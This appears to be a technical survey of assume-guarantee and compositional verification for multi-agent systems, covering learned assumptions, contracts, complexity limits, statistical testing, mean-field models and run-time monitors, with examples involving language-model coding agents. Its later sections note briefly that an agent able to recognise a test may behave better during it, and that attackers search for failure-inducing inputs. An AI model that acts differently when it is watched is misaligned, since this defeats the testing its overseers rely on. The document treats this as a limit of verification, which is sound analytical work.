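3. The checker tests the first premise and finds a violation. With the run in, send, ack, in, the sender takes two inputs without an output between them. The part of this run that concerns the receiver is send, ack, so L* learns that it must forbid this sequence.
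4. After more queries, L* conjectures an automaton with two states. The first state allows send and ack but not out, and send leads to the second state. The second state forbids ack, and out leads back to the first.
5. The first premise now holds. The second holds as well, because the receiver's cycle of send, out and ack fits the automaton. The checker concludes that P holds for the whole system.

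In this example, the final assumption is only slightly smaller than the receiver, with two states instead of three. It can leave out whether the receiver still has to send an acknowledgement after its output, because that does not affect P.

The second premise can fail because the system has a real error or because the assumption is too strict. For example, if the receiver acknowledged a message before producing its output, it could perform the sequence send, ack, which the assumption forbids. The checker would run the sender on this sequence, find that P fails, and report a real error. If P had held, L* would have used the sequence to refine the assumption.

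The loop always ends for finite-state components, because each conjecture has more states than the last and none has more than the weakest assumption. It often stops before reaching the weakest assumption, because it needs only an assumption that works for the actual M₂. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) notes that the learned assumption is often much smaller than the component it replaces. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu report large savings in time and memory on models of flight software, and in some cases the method finished where a search of the full system ran out of resources.

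If a component has infinitely many states, the checker can combine learning with abstraction. In a second version of the example, the sender reads a number x, replaces it with its remainder after division by 5, and sends an "invalid" message if the result is greater than 5. The real sender can never send this message, but an abstraction that records only whether x is zero or positive allows it, causing a false alarm. When the checker replays the run on the real sender, the run fails, so the checker refines the abstraction to also record whether x is greater than 5 and can then prove the property.

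For larger groups, *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Dai, Benini and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule that treats all agents alike. Each agent Mᵢ has its own assumption Aᵢ, and the checker proves ⟨Aᵢ⟩ Mᵢ ⟨P⟩ for each agent. A final premise requires that any behaviour that breaks all the assumptions at once still satisfies P. The rule is sound because every run either satisfies at least one assumption, in which case the agent with that assumption guarantees P, or satisfies none, in which case the final premise guarantees it. Dai and colleagues learned the assumptions with a modified L* and tested their design method on three real robots.

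### Contracts

Engineers can also write the assumption and guarantee before they build the component, instead of using them only to prove something about an existing one. Such a pair is a *contract*. Abadi and Lamport explain that reusable components need contracts because their designers do not know where others will use them, and so have to state what each component relies on. When someone splits a known system into parts, the surroundings of each part are the other parts. A component can later be replaced safely, without checking the others again, if the replacement assumes no more and guarantees no less than the original.

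Contracts also show which promises depend on a language model. If the coding agents are language models that send their own release messages, nobody can prove from their weights that they release only locks they hold. The designer can avoid having to assume this by making the lock manager record who holds each lock and ignore release messages from anyone else. With n agents, this increases the manager's states from four to at most (n + 1)², which is 10,201 for a hundred agents. That is still easy to search, and the guarantee no longer depends on how the models behave.

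*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses contracts for protocols with any number of participants. In its main example, a transaction manager coordinates several resource managers, which must either all commit a database change or all abort it. A resource manager that is still working can abort on its own, but once it is ready, it sends a "prepared" message and can no longer do so. To prove that the resource managers never disagree, it is therefore enough to assume that the transaction manager commits only after all of them have prepared and never issues both a commit and an abort. The transaction manager's program guarantees this assumption.

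To prove a contract, Dardik and Kang look for an inductive invariant of one component, a condition that none of its steps can break. Together, these local invariants form an invariant of the whole system. The global invariant would be much harder to find directly, because the search would have to consider every step of every component at once. With their method, they found an invariant for a replication protocol from the database company MongoDB, which no existing automatic method could do, but they had to do part of the work by hand.

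*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies contracts to agents that learn by trial and error. One of its test problems is a maze in which a knight, a rook and a king move as in chess. They must press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The method splits the task into one contract per step, such as "press the yellow plate after the red gate has opened". Each contract includes a time limit and a minimum probability of success.

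An algorithm assigns the contracts to agents, trains each agent on its part, measures how often each one succeeds and reassigns the work if necessary. If a task has ten steps in sequence and each succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever state the previous step ended in, the team succeeds at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of the time. In three benchmarks, each with five training runs, the trained teams succeeded in every final evaluation. Comparable methods that trained the team without contracts needed roughly 7 to 11 times as much training time.

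The success rates are estimated from test runs, not proven. The method also assumes that every agent can idle without disturbing the others. This is true in the maze because several pieces can share a square, but robots idling in a narrow corridor would block each other.

### Probabilities

Assumptions and guarantees can also be probabilities. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, give an example with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

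- The probability that the sender has a collision is below 0.1.
- If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

A rule that Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues published in 2013 implies that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. The third statement already gives the overall probability of delivery, so 0.7 does not need to be multiplied by 0.8. To check the statement about the channel, a tool examines only the channel and searches for a way of resolving its free choices that keeps the probability of a collision below 0.1 and the probability of a broadcast below 0.8. If there is none, the statement holds.

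Engineers may know only that a channel loses between 1 and 5 per cent of messages. We can model this as an opponent who picks the actual rate from that range. Mertens and colleagues prove that the rules remain sound if the opponent may choose a new rate at every step, based on everything that has happened so far, and if any mixture of two allowed sets of probabilities is also allowed. The rules do not carry over directly if the opponent must choose each rate once and keep it. They can also fail if a tool uses interval arithmetic to combine the ranges of different components.

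Learning assumptions is harder in this setting. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) reports that earlier attempts either relied on an incomplete rule or used algorithms that might never finish. It proposes a new method for learning assumptions that are themselves probabilistic systems.

### Strategic ability and the voting experiments

The same approach can show what a coalition is able to achieve. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, give a rule for agents with imperfect information. It has two premises:

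1. Each member of the coalition has a strategy that achieves its own goal in any surroundings that satisfy its assumption.
2. The agents near that member, meaning those linked to it by a limited number of shared variables, guarantee the assumption.

It follows that the coalition can achieve all these goals together. Each assumption over-approximates the member's surroundings, so a strategy that works under the assumption also works in the real system.

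The rule also holds for agents with perfect recall. Whether a coalition of such agents can achieve a goal is undecidable in general, but the rule replaces this question with questions about single agents, which an algorithm can answer in exponential time. The rule cannot prove every ability that a coalition has, because some goals require the members to coordinate.

Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, tested the rule on a voting model. Each voter chooses one of two candidates and then decides whether to show the vote to a coercer, who may punish the voter or not. The formula to check was

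⟨⟨voter 1⟩⟩ G (¬punished₁ ∨ voted₁ = 1)

which means that voter 1 can make sure of never being punished after failing to vote for candidate 1. A person can see at once that this is true, because voter 1 can simply vote for candidate 1. The experiment therefore tests how well the method copes with size, not with a difficult property.

The table compares a search of the full model with a search of voter 1's surroundings that uses a simplified coercer as the assumption. The times are for an approximate method that is always right when it gives an answer but sometimes gives none. The time limit was two hours on a server with 991 gigabytes of memory.

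| Voters | Full model: states | Full model: time | With assumption: states | With assumption: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | under 0.1 s | 161 | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 12,200 | 0.8 s | 1,127 | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | 279,000 | 30 s | 7,889 | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 6.43 million | timed out | 55,200 | 8 s |
| 6 | timed out | timed out | 386,000 | 135 s |
| 7 | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |

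The full model has 23ⁿ states for n voters, and the model with the assumption has 23 × 7ⁿ⁻¹. Each additional voter multiplies the number of states by 7 instead of 23. This makes two more voters feasible, but the growth is still exponential.

In these tests a person wrote the assumption. *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) presents a tool that generates assumptions automatically. It combines the agents close to the one under examination and removes the variables that this agent cannot read. On the voting model it produced the same numbers of states. The full search ran out of memory with four voters, while the search with the automatic assumption took 0.8 seconds for four and 11 seconds for five. The coalition was a single voter, so there was no need to divide the goal among several agents.

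The 2023 paper tested a case where the goal has to be divided. A team of factory robots must keep all their batteries charged until one of them delivers a package. Mikulski and colleagues guessed that the first robot could deliver a package on its own, so the others only had to save their energy. For two robots in one configuration, the approximate method ran for 13 seconds on the full model of 110,000 states without reaching an answer. On the divided problem, it took half a second to confirm that the robots could achieve the goal, partly because the method works much better for single agents than for coalitions. With a third robot in the same factory, the method ran out of memory on the full model but took 58 seconds on the divided problem. With four robots, it timed out even on the divided problem.

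## What decomposition costs and where it fails

Dividing the robots' task let the checker handle one more robot before timing out. No decomposition method can save this much work on every system, because that would make a PSPACE-complete problem easy.

Suppose that n agents, M₁ to Mₙ, obey a safety rule. A verifier can apply the basic assume-guarantee rule repeatedly. It looks for an assumption A₁ under which M₁ guarantees the safety rule, then an assumption A₂ under which M₂ guarantees A₁, and so on, until Mₙ guarantees the last assumption in any environment. Each check involves one agent and at most two assumptions. If the assumptions could always be small deterministic automata, the verifier could check the whole chain in polynomial time, and the chain would be a short certificate that the group obeys the rule. But deciding whether a group obeys a safety rule is PSPACE-complete, so NP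 would then equal PSPACE. If an algorithm could also find the assumptions in polynomial time, P would equal PSPACE.

Unless NP equals PSPACE, some groups of agents obey their rule, but every chain of assumptions proving that they do contains an assumption of more than polynomial size. The same argument applies to any other proof rule whose premises a checker can test in polynomial time.

### How large an assumption can get

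Suppose ten agents each store one bit, initially 0. A client can write a new bit to any of them and read it back. The safety rule requires every read to return the bit last written to that agent. The ten agents have 1,024 joint states, one for each pattern of bits.

If M₁ is the client and M₂ is all ten agents together, the assumption also needs at least 1,024 states. After the client writes a pattern, the assumption must allow the ten reads that return it, because the real agents return it. If two different patterns led to the same state, the assumption would allow the same ten reads after both, and at least one read would be wrong for one of the patterns. Each of the 1,024 patterns therefore needs its own state, which makes the assumption as large as the component it replaces. With thirty agents, it needs over a billion states.

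A different split avoids this. The safety rule consists of ten rules, one per agent, and the rule for the third agent needs only a two-state assumption about that agent. Much of the work in decomposition is finding such a split, and one may not exist.

A learned assumption can also be larger than the component that needs it. L* works towards the weakest assumption, a deterministic automaton that has to account for every hidden choice M₁ might have made so far. This automaton can have exponentially more states than M₁.

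### Assumptions written as formulas

A temporal-logic formula is often much shorter than an automaton with the same meaning, so it is a convenient way to write an assumption, but checking a component under that assumption can take a very long time. In 1995 Vardi gave an algorithm for guarantees in the branching-time logic CTL and assumptions in linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of G and F. Its running time is linear in the size of the component and of the guarantee, but doubly exponential in the length of the assumption. If checking takes 2^(2ᵏ) steps for an assumption of k symbols, going from four symbols to five raises the number of steps from 65,536 to over four billion.

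Vardi also proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and is known to be larger than PSPACE. Without an assumption, checking a CTL formula takes only linear time in the size of an explicitly described component.

Kupferman and Vardi's *An automata-theoretic approach to modular model checking* (2000) extended the analysis to assumptions and guarantees in ∀CTL and ∀CTL*, the fragments of CTL and CTL* that can express "on every run" but not "on some run". One of their techniques builds a maximal model, a system that includes every behaviour the assumption allows and can stand in for the component's surroundings. Modular model checking is PSPACE-complete for ∀CTL and EXPSPACE-complete for ∀CTL*. With an LTL assumption, it remains EXPSPACE-hard even if the guarantee is one fixed ∀CTL formula, so the assumption alone can make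 the problem this hard.

These are worst cases, and many useful assumptions are short. For example, the assumption that agents release only locks they hold needs just a small automaton for each agent, and checking it involves no large translation.

### Why circular rules miss some correct systems

McMillan's circular rule is sound but incomplete. In 2003, Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, proved that this is unavoidable for a broad class of rules. The theorem uses three terms in a precise sense:

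- A rule is circular if its premises do not logically imply its conclusion, so that it needs a side condition to be sound.
- It is compositional if no premise and no part of the side condition examines both components at once.
- It is complete if the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion are true.

The theorem also requires infinitely many possible components, with the set of behaviours that two components share being the same for every pair. For safety properties, two different actions are enough to construct such components.

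Suppose two agents perform every action together, and the possible actions are a and b. Agent 1 can switch from a to b only after exactly i steps, and agent 2 only after exactly j steps. Because they must switch together, b can happen if and only if i equals j.

Let P₁ and P₂ both be "b never happens". The circular premises are then true for all i and j, because each assumes what it is meant to prove. A sound and complete rule therefore needs a side condition that holds exactly when i and j differ. But a compositional side condition can use only a fixed number of yes-or-no facts about each agent separately, such as whether i is even or above 100. With r such facts there are at most 2ʳ combinations of answers, so two different numbers, say 3 and 7, must share a combination. The side condition then has the same value for (3, 7), where the conclusion is true, and (7, 7), where it is false.

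The theorem does not cover the basic rule, which is complete but not circular. It also does not contradict Namjoshi and Trefler's sound and complete circular rule, which lets the verifier add auxiliary assertions about the interface between the components. In the example, a suitable assertion is "b can first happen only after exactly i steps". Agent 1 guarantees this, so agent 2 never joins in b if j differs from i. But somebody has to find the assertion, and an automaton for it has to count to i. Maier describes this as a trade that makes the parts easier to check but the proof harder to find.

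### Comparisons with checking the whole system

Worst-case results don't show whether decomposition is usually worthwhile. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, found that their success on large verification problems depended critically on constructing suitable abstractions. Once algorithms could learn assumptions automatically, it became possible to test systematically whether decomposition usually helps.

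In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tested whether assume-guarantee reasoning can verify larger systems than checking the whole system at once. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing the system into two parts, using two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks. They called the results discouraging. Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger.

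In 2009, Chen, Farzan and colleagues returned to the LTSA benchmarks in *Learning Minimal Separating DFA's for Compositional Verification*, with an algorithm that looks for a small assumption instead of working towards the weakest one. They tried 89 problems with two to four components. No compositional method finished within 10,000 seconds on 30 of them, and another ten had trivial single-state assumptions. The new algorithm was the fastest compositional method on 30 of the remaining 49.

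Checking the whole system was usually faster still. The best compositional method was faster on only four of the 49 problems, all from benchmarks 1 and 22. The table shows some of the new algorithm's results.

| Benchmark | Components | States in the assumption | New algorithm | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.1 s | 0.08 s |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 s | 4.2 s |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 508 s | 0.08 s |
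| 22 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 s | 0.3 s |
| 22 | 4 | 3 | 11 s | 33 s |
| 32 | 2 | 3 | 9.9 s | 0.1 s |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 886 s | 382 s |

On benchmarks 1, 22 and 32, the new algorithm's running time grew more slowly than the time needed to check the whole system, so it might also be faster on larger versions of benchmark 32. The older method based on L* often learned an assumption that did not reduce the work. In one case, the assumption had 193 states, while M₁ combined with the safety rule had 195. Learning it took 891 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds to check the whole system.

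*Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) reports a more favourable result. Its tool splits a TLA+ description into small components, regroups them, and adds one group at a time until the groups so far are enough to rule out an error. One test used a protocol in which resource managers jointly commit or abort a database change. With ten resource managers, the model checker TLC had not finished after an hour, while the tool took 92 seconds with the original components and 51 seconds after the best regrouping.

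With one thread and groupings chosen by hand, the tool verified 29 benchmarks within ten minutes each, compared with 24 for TLC. The tool and TLC were each faster on 14 benchmarks. When the tool chose the groupings automatically and ran four strategies in parallel, it verified 32, while TLC with four threads still verified 24. One of the four strategies was TLC on the whole system, so not all 32 are successes for decomposition. The single-threaded tool was faster on every benchmark that split into at least four components. This suggests that the gains depend on how well a system can be split into components. The 2008 experiments, which tried every way of splitting a system in two, could only partly explore this.

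### Locally correct agents that deadlock

A poor split wastes time but does not produce a false proof. A proof that leaves out the other agents is more dangerous. In the two-file example, agent 1 locks A first and agent 2 locks B first. Each works correctly when tested alone with the lock manager, but together they can deadlock.

Adding an assumption about the other agent does not necessarily help. Consider the triple

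⟨agent 2 eventually releases every lock it gets⟩ agent 1 ⟨agent 1 eventually releases every lock it gets⟩

and the same triple with the agents exchanged. Both are true, but the conclusion that both agents always release their locks is false, because circular reasoning of this kind can fail for liveness properties.

Requiring every agent to lock A before B removes the circularity. The proof for an agent that has just locked A no longer needs the assumption that another agent eventually does something. It needs only the assumption that no agent holds B without A, which each agent's program guarantees whatever the others do. This is a safety property, and it does not depend on the guarantee it supports.

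The same idea works for any number of locks. Each lock has a number, and agents may request only locks with higher numbers than those they already hold. At any moment, the agent holding the highest-numbered lock in use can continue, because any lock it still needs has a higher number and is therefore free, so there is no deadlock.

Under the shared rule, an agent that needs B now and might need A later must either lock A early or release B and start again. Someone also has to choose the order for the whole group, because locking B first would work equally well if everyone did it.

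### Safe alone, unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, presents a theorem about a similar failure in groups of AI agents. The model has four premises:

1. There is a finite set of capabilities, such as reading a customer's billing history, and each agent starts with some of them.
2. Rules specify which capabilities together produce new ones. A rule applies as soon as all its ingredients are present, and capabilities are never lost.
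3. Some capabilities are forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden one.
4. Agents that work together pool all their capabilities.

The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The counterexample has two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and one rule, which produces f from u₁ and u₂ together. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the pair can reach f. This could not happen if every rule had just one ingredient, because one of the agents could then reach alone anything the pair could reach.

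Spera acknowledges that the effect is well known in logic, in the theory of Petri nets and in computer security, where attackers combine minor privileges into major ones, and presents his contribution as a precise formulation for AI agents. In 900 recorded sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks, 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure shows that such rules are common, but it does not measure how often they lead to something forbidden.

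*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), a companion paper, applies the model to a telephone company. In its example, a system that can read both billing histories and payment data can also export account data in bulk, which is forbidden. The paper describes a billing agent and a payment agent as safe alone and unsafe together, but under its own rules the billing agent is unsafe alone. That agent can read billing histories, and its abilities to classify requests and look up customers together let it read payment data. The example works if the billing agent can only read billing histories and the payment agent can only read payment data.

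Checking a given group is easy in this model. An algorithm pools the capabilities and applies the rules until nothing new appears, which takes time linear in the total length of the rules. Spera also proposes listing in advance all the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe if any one capability is removed. Recognising such a set is also easy, because one can run the fast check on the whole set and again with each capability left out. Spera is therefore mistaken in stating that this problem is coNP-complete, which would make it hard unless P equals NP. The obstacle to listing the sets is how many there can be. If a forbidden act needs thirty ingredients and two different capabilities can supply each, there are over a billion.

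The theorem rules out certificates that approve an agent for use in any group on the basis of testing it alone. It does not affect assume-guarantee proofs, because "safe alone" is a much weaker claim than "safe in any surroundings". The triple ⟨true⟩ agent 1 ⟨f is never reached⟩ is false in the counterexample, since some surroundings supply u₂. One can instead prove that f is never reached if nobody gives agent 1 access to u₂ and agent 1 keeps u₁ to itself. A verifier then has to check agent 2 against that assumption. The check fails and reveals the danger if agent 2 shares u₂, while the pair is safe if agent 2 provably keeps u₂ to itself.

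Spera's model cannot represent the second case because it assumes that cooperating agents always pool everything. The same assumption lets him claim that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". He contrasts his method, which finds everything that a growing set of capabilities can reach, with assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks a fixed system against a property stated in advance. His method is useful when agents join a group during operation, although its answer is only as complete as the list of rules.

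### Confidentiality

Safety properties concern one run at a time, so a proof about an over-approximation carries over to the real system. A proof of confidentiality may not carry over, because confidentiality compares different runs. A typical definition requires that every value of the secret remain possible whatever an observer sees, and the real system may lack some of the runs that make this true of the over-approximation.

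For example, suppose a model allows a component to output 0 or 1 whatever the secret bit is. The output then reveals nothing about the bit. A real component that always outputs the secret bit has only behaviours that the model allows, yet it reveals the bit. The basic rule replaces a component with an assumption that over-approximates it, so it is not sound for this kind of property.

Two components can also reveal a secret together even if neither reveals it alone. Suppose agent 1 publishes a password after flipping some of its bits according to a random key, and agent 2 publishes the key. Each message on its own is a random string, but anyone who reads both can recover the password. In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that a standard definition of confidentiality can hold for two systems and fail when they are connected. He proposed a stricter definition, restrictiveness, that still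 holds when systems satisfying it are connected. To certify confidentiality part by part, designers must prove a stronger property like this about each part.

### When nobody can enforce the assumptions

In the lock example, the verifier can read each agent's program and confirm that it locks A first. This check is often impossible for language-model agents that learn, receive updates or belong to another company. The triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ is still true, but nobody has proved that M's surroundings satisfy the assumption A.

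One broken assumption can affect agents that follow every rule. If one agent in a hundred locks B first, it can hold B while another agent holds A. Each then waits for the other to release its lock, and the remaining 98 can never edit again. If each of the hundred independently keeps to the order with probability 0.99, the probability that they all do is about 37 per cent. Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, since a prompt that misleads one may mislead them all.

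The contracts that Klukas and Neary used for teams of learning agents are based on success rates measured in test runs. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time with its current partners may do worse when those partners adapt, because it then faces situations that were rare during testing.

Circular rules for safety give limited protection, because nothing can go wrong before some agent first breaks its own guarantee. This helps establish who was responsible but does not undo the damage. Operators can do more if agents must act through a component that the operators control. For example, if a lock manager refuses lock B to any agent that does not hold lock A, operators can prove the locking order by verifying one small program, instead of assuming that a hundred agents follow it.

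Where no such component exists, an assumption may still hold because agents gain nothing by breaking it, as with the locking order among agents that all want to edit. This does not protect against an agent that wants to stop the others.

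## Sampling, averages and run-time checks

When engineers can neither prove how a group of agents will behave nor enforce the assumptions a proof would need, they can still estimate how often the group fails, predict its average behaviour or monitor it while it runs. These methods do not search all the joint states, so the computation they need grows slowly with the number of agents, but each leaves open some question that a proof would settle.

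### Simulating and counting

Statistical model checking simulates a system many times with random choices and counts the runs that break the rule. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, contrast it with numerical methods, which compute or approximate the exact probability from the model. A simulator stores only the current joint state, which takes about 300 bits for a hundred coding agents. The time per run grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

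Simulation needs a probability for every choice in the model. If waiting agents toss a coin to decide which lock to request first, simulation can estimate the chance of a deadlock within 1,000 steps. If the model doesn't specify how agents choose, someone must first pick a rule for them, and the estimate holds only for that rule. It does not bound what could happen under other joint policies. Finding such a bound is the NEXP-hard problem for Dec-POMDPs.

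The number of runs follows from a bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 and Wassily Hoeffding later generalised. Suppose that each of k independent runs fails with the same unknown probability p. Let X be the number of failures and p̂ = X/k the observed failure rate. For any t > 0,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tkε) · E[e^(t(X − kp))]

Because the runs are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of k factors, one per run, and each factor is at most e^(t²/8). Setting t = 4ε turns the right-hand side into e^(−2kε²). The same bound applies to estimates that are too low, so the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2kε²). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

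k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, both ε and δ are 0.01, and the formula gives 26,492 runs. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the size of the sample, not the population. Raising the confidence to 99.99 per cent increases the number of runs to only 49,518, while reducing the error to at most 0.001 at the same 99 per cent confidence increases it to about 2.6 million.

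Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that a number of tools use statistical methods that give incorrect results more often than their stated error rates. One example is the textbook confidence interval, which has zero width when no run fails. If the true failure probability is 1 per cent, 50 runs contain no failure about 60 per cent of the time, and a tool that uses this interval then reports a failure probability of exactly zero. Budde and colleagues recommend the older Clopper–Pearson interval, which is always valid and needs fewer runs than the formula above.

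The simulator also needs a stopping condition. This is easy to set if the rule includes a time limit. Otherwise, the simulator must detect when the outcome of a run can no longer change, which in general can require storing as many states as the system has.

### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is useless if the true failure rate is one in a million. By the formula, estimating a rate to within one in a million with 99 per cent confidence requires 2.6 trillion runs.

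Testers can do better if they see no failures. The probability that k runs all pass is (1 − p)ᵏ, or about e^(−kp), which drops to 5 per cent when kp is about 3. After k clean runs, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is at most 3/k. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and recommends it to surgeons who might take a clean record as evidence that a technique is safe.

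Three million clean runs bound the failure rate at about one in a million. In a system with a billion interactions a day, that bound still allows about a thousand failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take three billion clean runs.

Two techniques reduce the number of runs needed when the model is available. Importance sampling changes the model to make failures more likely, then gives each observed failure less weight to compensate. Importance splitting concentrates on runs that are already close to failure. Suppose a failure requires six events in a row, each with probability 1/10 once the previous one has happened. The simulator starts 1,000 runs, saves the roughly 100 that reach the first event, starts 1,000 new runs from those saved states, and repeats the process for each later event. About 6,000 partial runs are enough to estimate all six probabilities, whereas plain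 simulation would produce on average one failure per million full runs.

Splitting needs a measure of how close a joint state is to failure, and *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes finding a good one as far from trivial. Splitting also doesn't help if the failure happens in a single unlikely step. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out that exhaustive model checking, unlike sampling, is limited by the number of states but not by the rarity of an event.

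### When the failure rate changes

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule of three needs independent events with a constant probability. The formula for k needs the same. Tests of AI agents can easily violate both conditions. Suppose three million runs come from 3,000 task descriptions, 1,000 from each, and whether a run fails depends only on its description. The testers then have only 3,000 independent observations, and the bound is one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

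Agents that learn or adapt to one another change their failure rate. Runs from before an update do not bound the rate after it, so a group that adapts every day would need three million new runs every day.

An agent may also behave differently in use than in tests. Users may ask for things that the testers did not think of, and an agent that can recognise a test may behave better during it. Attackers widen this difference by searching for inputs that cause failures. If one input in a billion causes a failure, three million random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times a day. Running more tests of the same kind only makes the estimate of the failure rate *in tests* more precise.

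### Replacing a population by its average

*Mean field approximation for (relatively) small populations* (Gast, 2019) identifies correlations as the main problem in simplifying a model of many agents. The probability that two agents are both in error is generally not the product of their separate probabilities, but mean-field approximation assumes that it is. Each agent then responds only to the average state of the population, which follows a differential equation.

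Suppose some agents in a large group have a false claim in their notes. Each of these misled agents sends the claim to a random agent twice an hour on average, and the recipient believes it. Misled agents also discover the error, at an average rate of once an hour each. If x is the fraction of agents that are misled, then

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x) − x

where the first term describes agents that become misled and the second describes corrections. If x starts at 10 per cent, it reaches about 42 per cent after three hours and then approaches 50 per cent. A thousand such agents have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, but the approximation needs only this one equation.

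Allmeier and Gast (2021) prove in *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* that, at any fixed time, the method gives the probability that a given agent is in a given state with an error of order 1/n, where n is the number of agents. The theorem holds even if all the agents are different and there are no identical agents to group to reduce the computation. The method then needs one equation for each local state of each agent, so the amount of computation grows linearly with n. Solving the equations for a data cache with 1,000 items of differing popularity took about a second.

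A correction term reduces the error to order 1/n², but the number of equations then grows with n². Solving them for the cache took 14 seconds with 100 items, and with 300 items the computation had not finished after 30 seconds. The correction is most useful for small groups of similar agents, where it needs little computation. *A Refined Mean Field Approximation* (Gast and Van Houdt, 2018) reports errors that are often below 1 per cent with ten agents.

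The 1/n theorem has several conditions:

- Each change of state involves at most a fixed number of agents, however large the group is.
- The changes happen independently of one another.
- Any particular pair of agents interacts at a rate of at most a constant divided by n, so no single agent dominates. The coding agents fail this condition because they all deal with the same lock manager.
- The time is finite. In the example, chance eventually removes the last copy of the false claim from any finite group, and the claim cannot come back. The equation nevertheless keeps x near 50 per cent for ever.

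The version in *The Mean Drift* (2017) also requires the average change to depend smoothly on the state of the population. This excludes a rule such as "everyone stops as soon as half the group has stopped".

Even when the conditions hold, the method cannot establish that a bad event never happens. If two agents out of a million edit the same file at once, the fraction of agents in any state changes by at most two in a million, which is about the size of the method's error. The method is better suited to questions about one agent's typical experience. In *Fluid Model Checking*, Bortolussi and Hillston (2012) model a single agent in detail and let all the others affect it only through their average. They then check temporal-logic formulas about that agent, such as that its probability of being misled within an hour is below 20 per cent. They prove that the answers become correct as the population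 grows.

### Copies that err together

Suppose that 1,000 copies of one language model each fail on 1 per cent of prompts. If they fail independently, about ten are wrong at any time, and almost never more than thirty. If they all receive the same prompt and fail on the same prompts, none is wrong 99 per cent of the time, and all 1,000 are wrong 1 per cent of the time. The average number wrong is ten either way, so the average does not distinguish the two cases.

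When the copies share errors, adding more of them does not help. The fraction of agents that are wrong keeps jumping between 0 and 100 per cent, whereas with independent errors it would settle closer to 1 per cent as the group grew. The jumps occur because one prompt changes the state of every agent at once, which violates the approximation's condition that each change involves at most a fixed number of agents. An analyst could apply the approximation separately to each kind of prompt, but would have to know in advance which prompts cause errors.

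### What a monitor can decide

Run-time monitoring checks only the run that takes place. In *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, Bauer and Falcone (2011) use three verdicts after each step: "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise.

For the rule against simultaneous editing, the verdict stays "unknown", however long the run lasts, unless two agents edit at once, which makes it "false". For the formula "some agent eventually edits", the verdict can become "true" but never "false". For the requirement that the agents never all wait for ever, it always stays "unknown", because any finite run could still go on to satisfy or violate the requirement. Designers can replace this requirement with a deadline, such as "in any 100 steps, some agent is idle or edits". The deadline is a safety property, so a monitor can detect when the agents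 violate it.

A monitor can work by rewriting its formula after each step. For example, the formula G p means that p holds now and that G p holds from the next step on. If p is false now, the formula becomes false. Otherwise, the monitor carries G p forward. The work depends on the formula, not on the number of joint states. Some formulas grow as the monitor rewrites them, although simplification usually prevents this in practice.

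### Monitors with partial views

In many groups, no single monitor can observe everything. Bauer and Falcone attach a monitor to each component and let the monitors exchange partly evaluated formulas. Suppose the formula is F (a ∧ b ∧ c), which means that a, b and c all hold at the same step eventually, and each of three monitors can observe only one of these facts. When the first monitor observes that a is true, it cannot yet decide the formula, so it rewrites it as "either b and c were true one step ago, or the event is still to come" and sends it to a monitor that can check b. In one example, a, b and c all hold at step 1, and the monitors establish this at step 3.

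With n components, the verdict comes at most n steps late, and each monitor has to store only the last n events. In tests with three components and random formulas, the monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as they would have sent to a central monitor.

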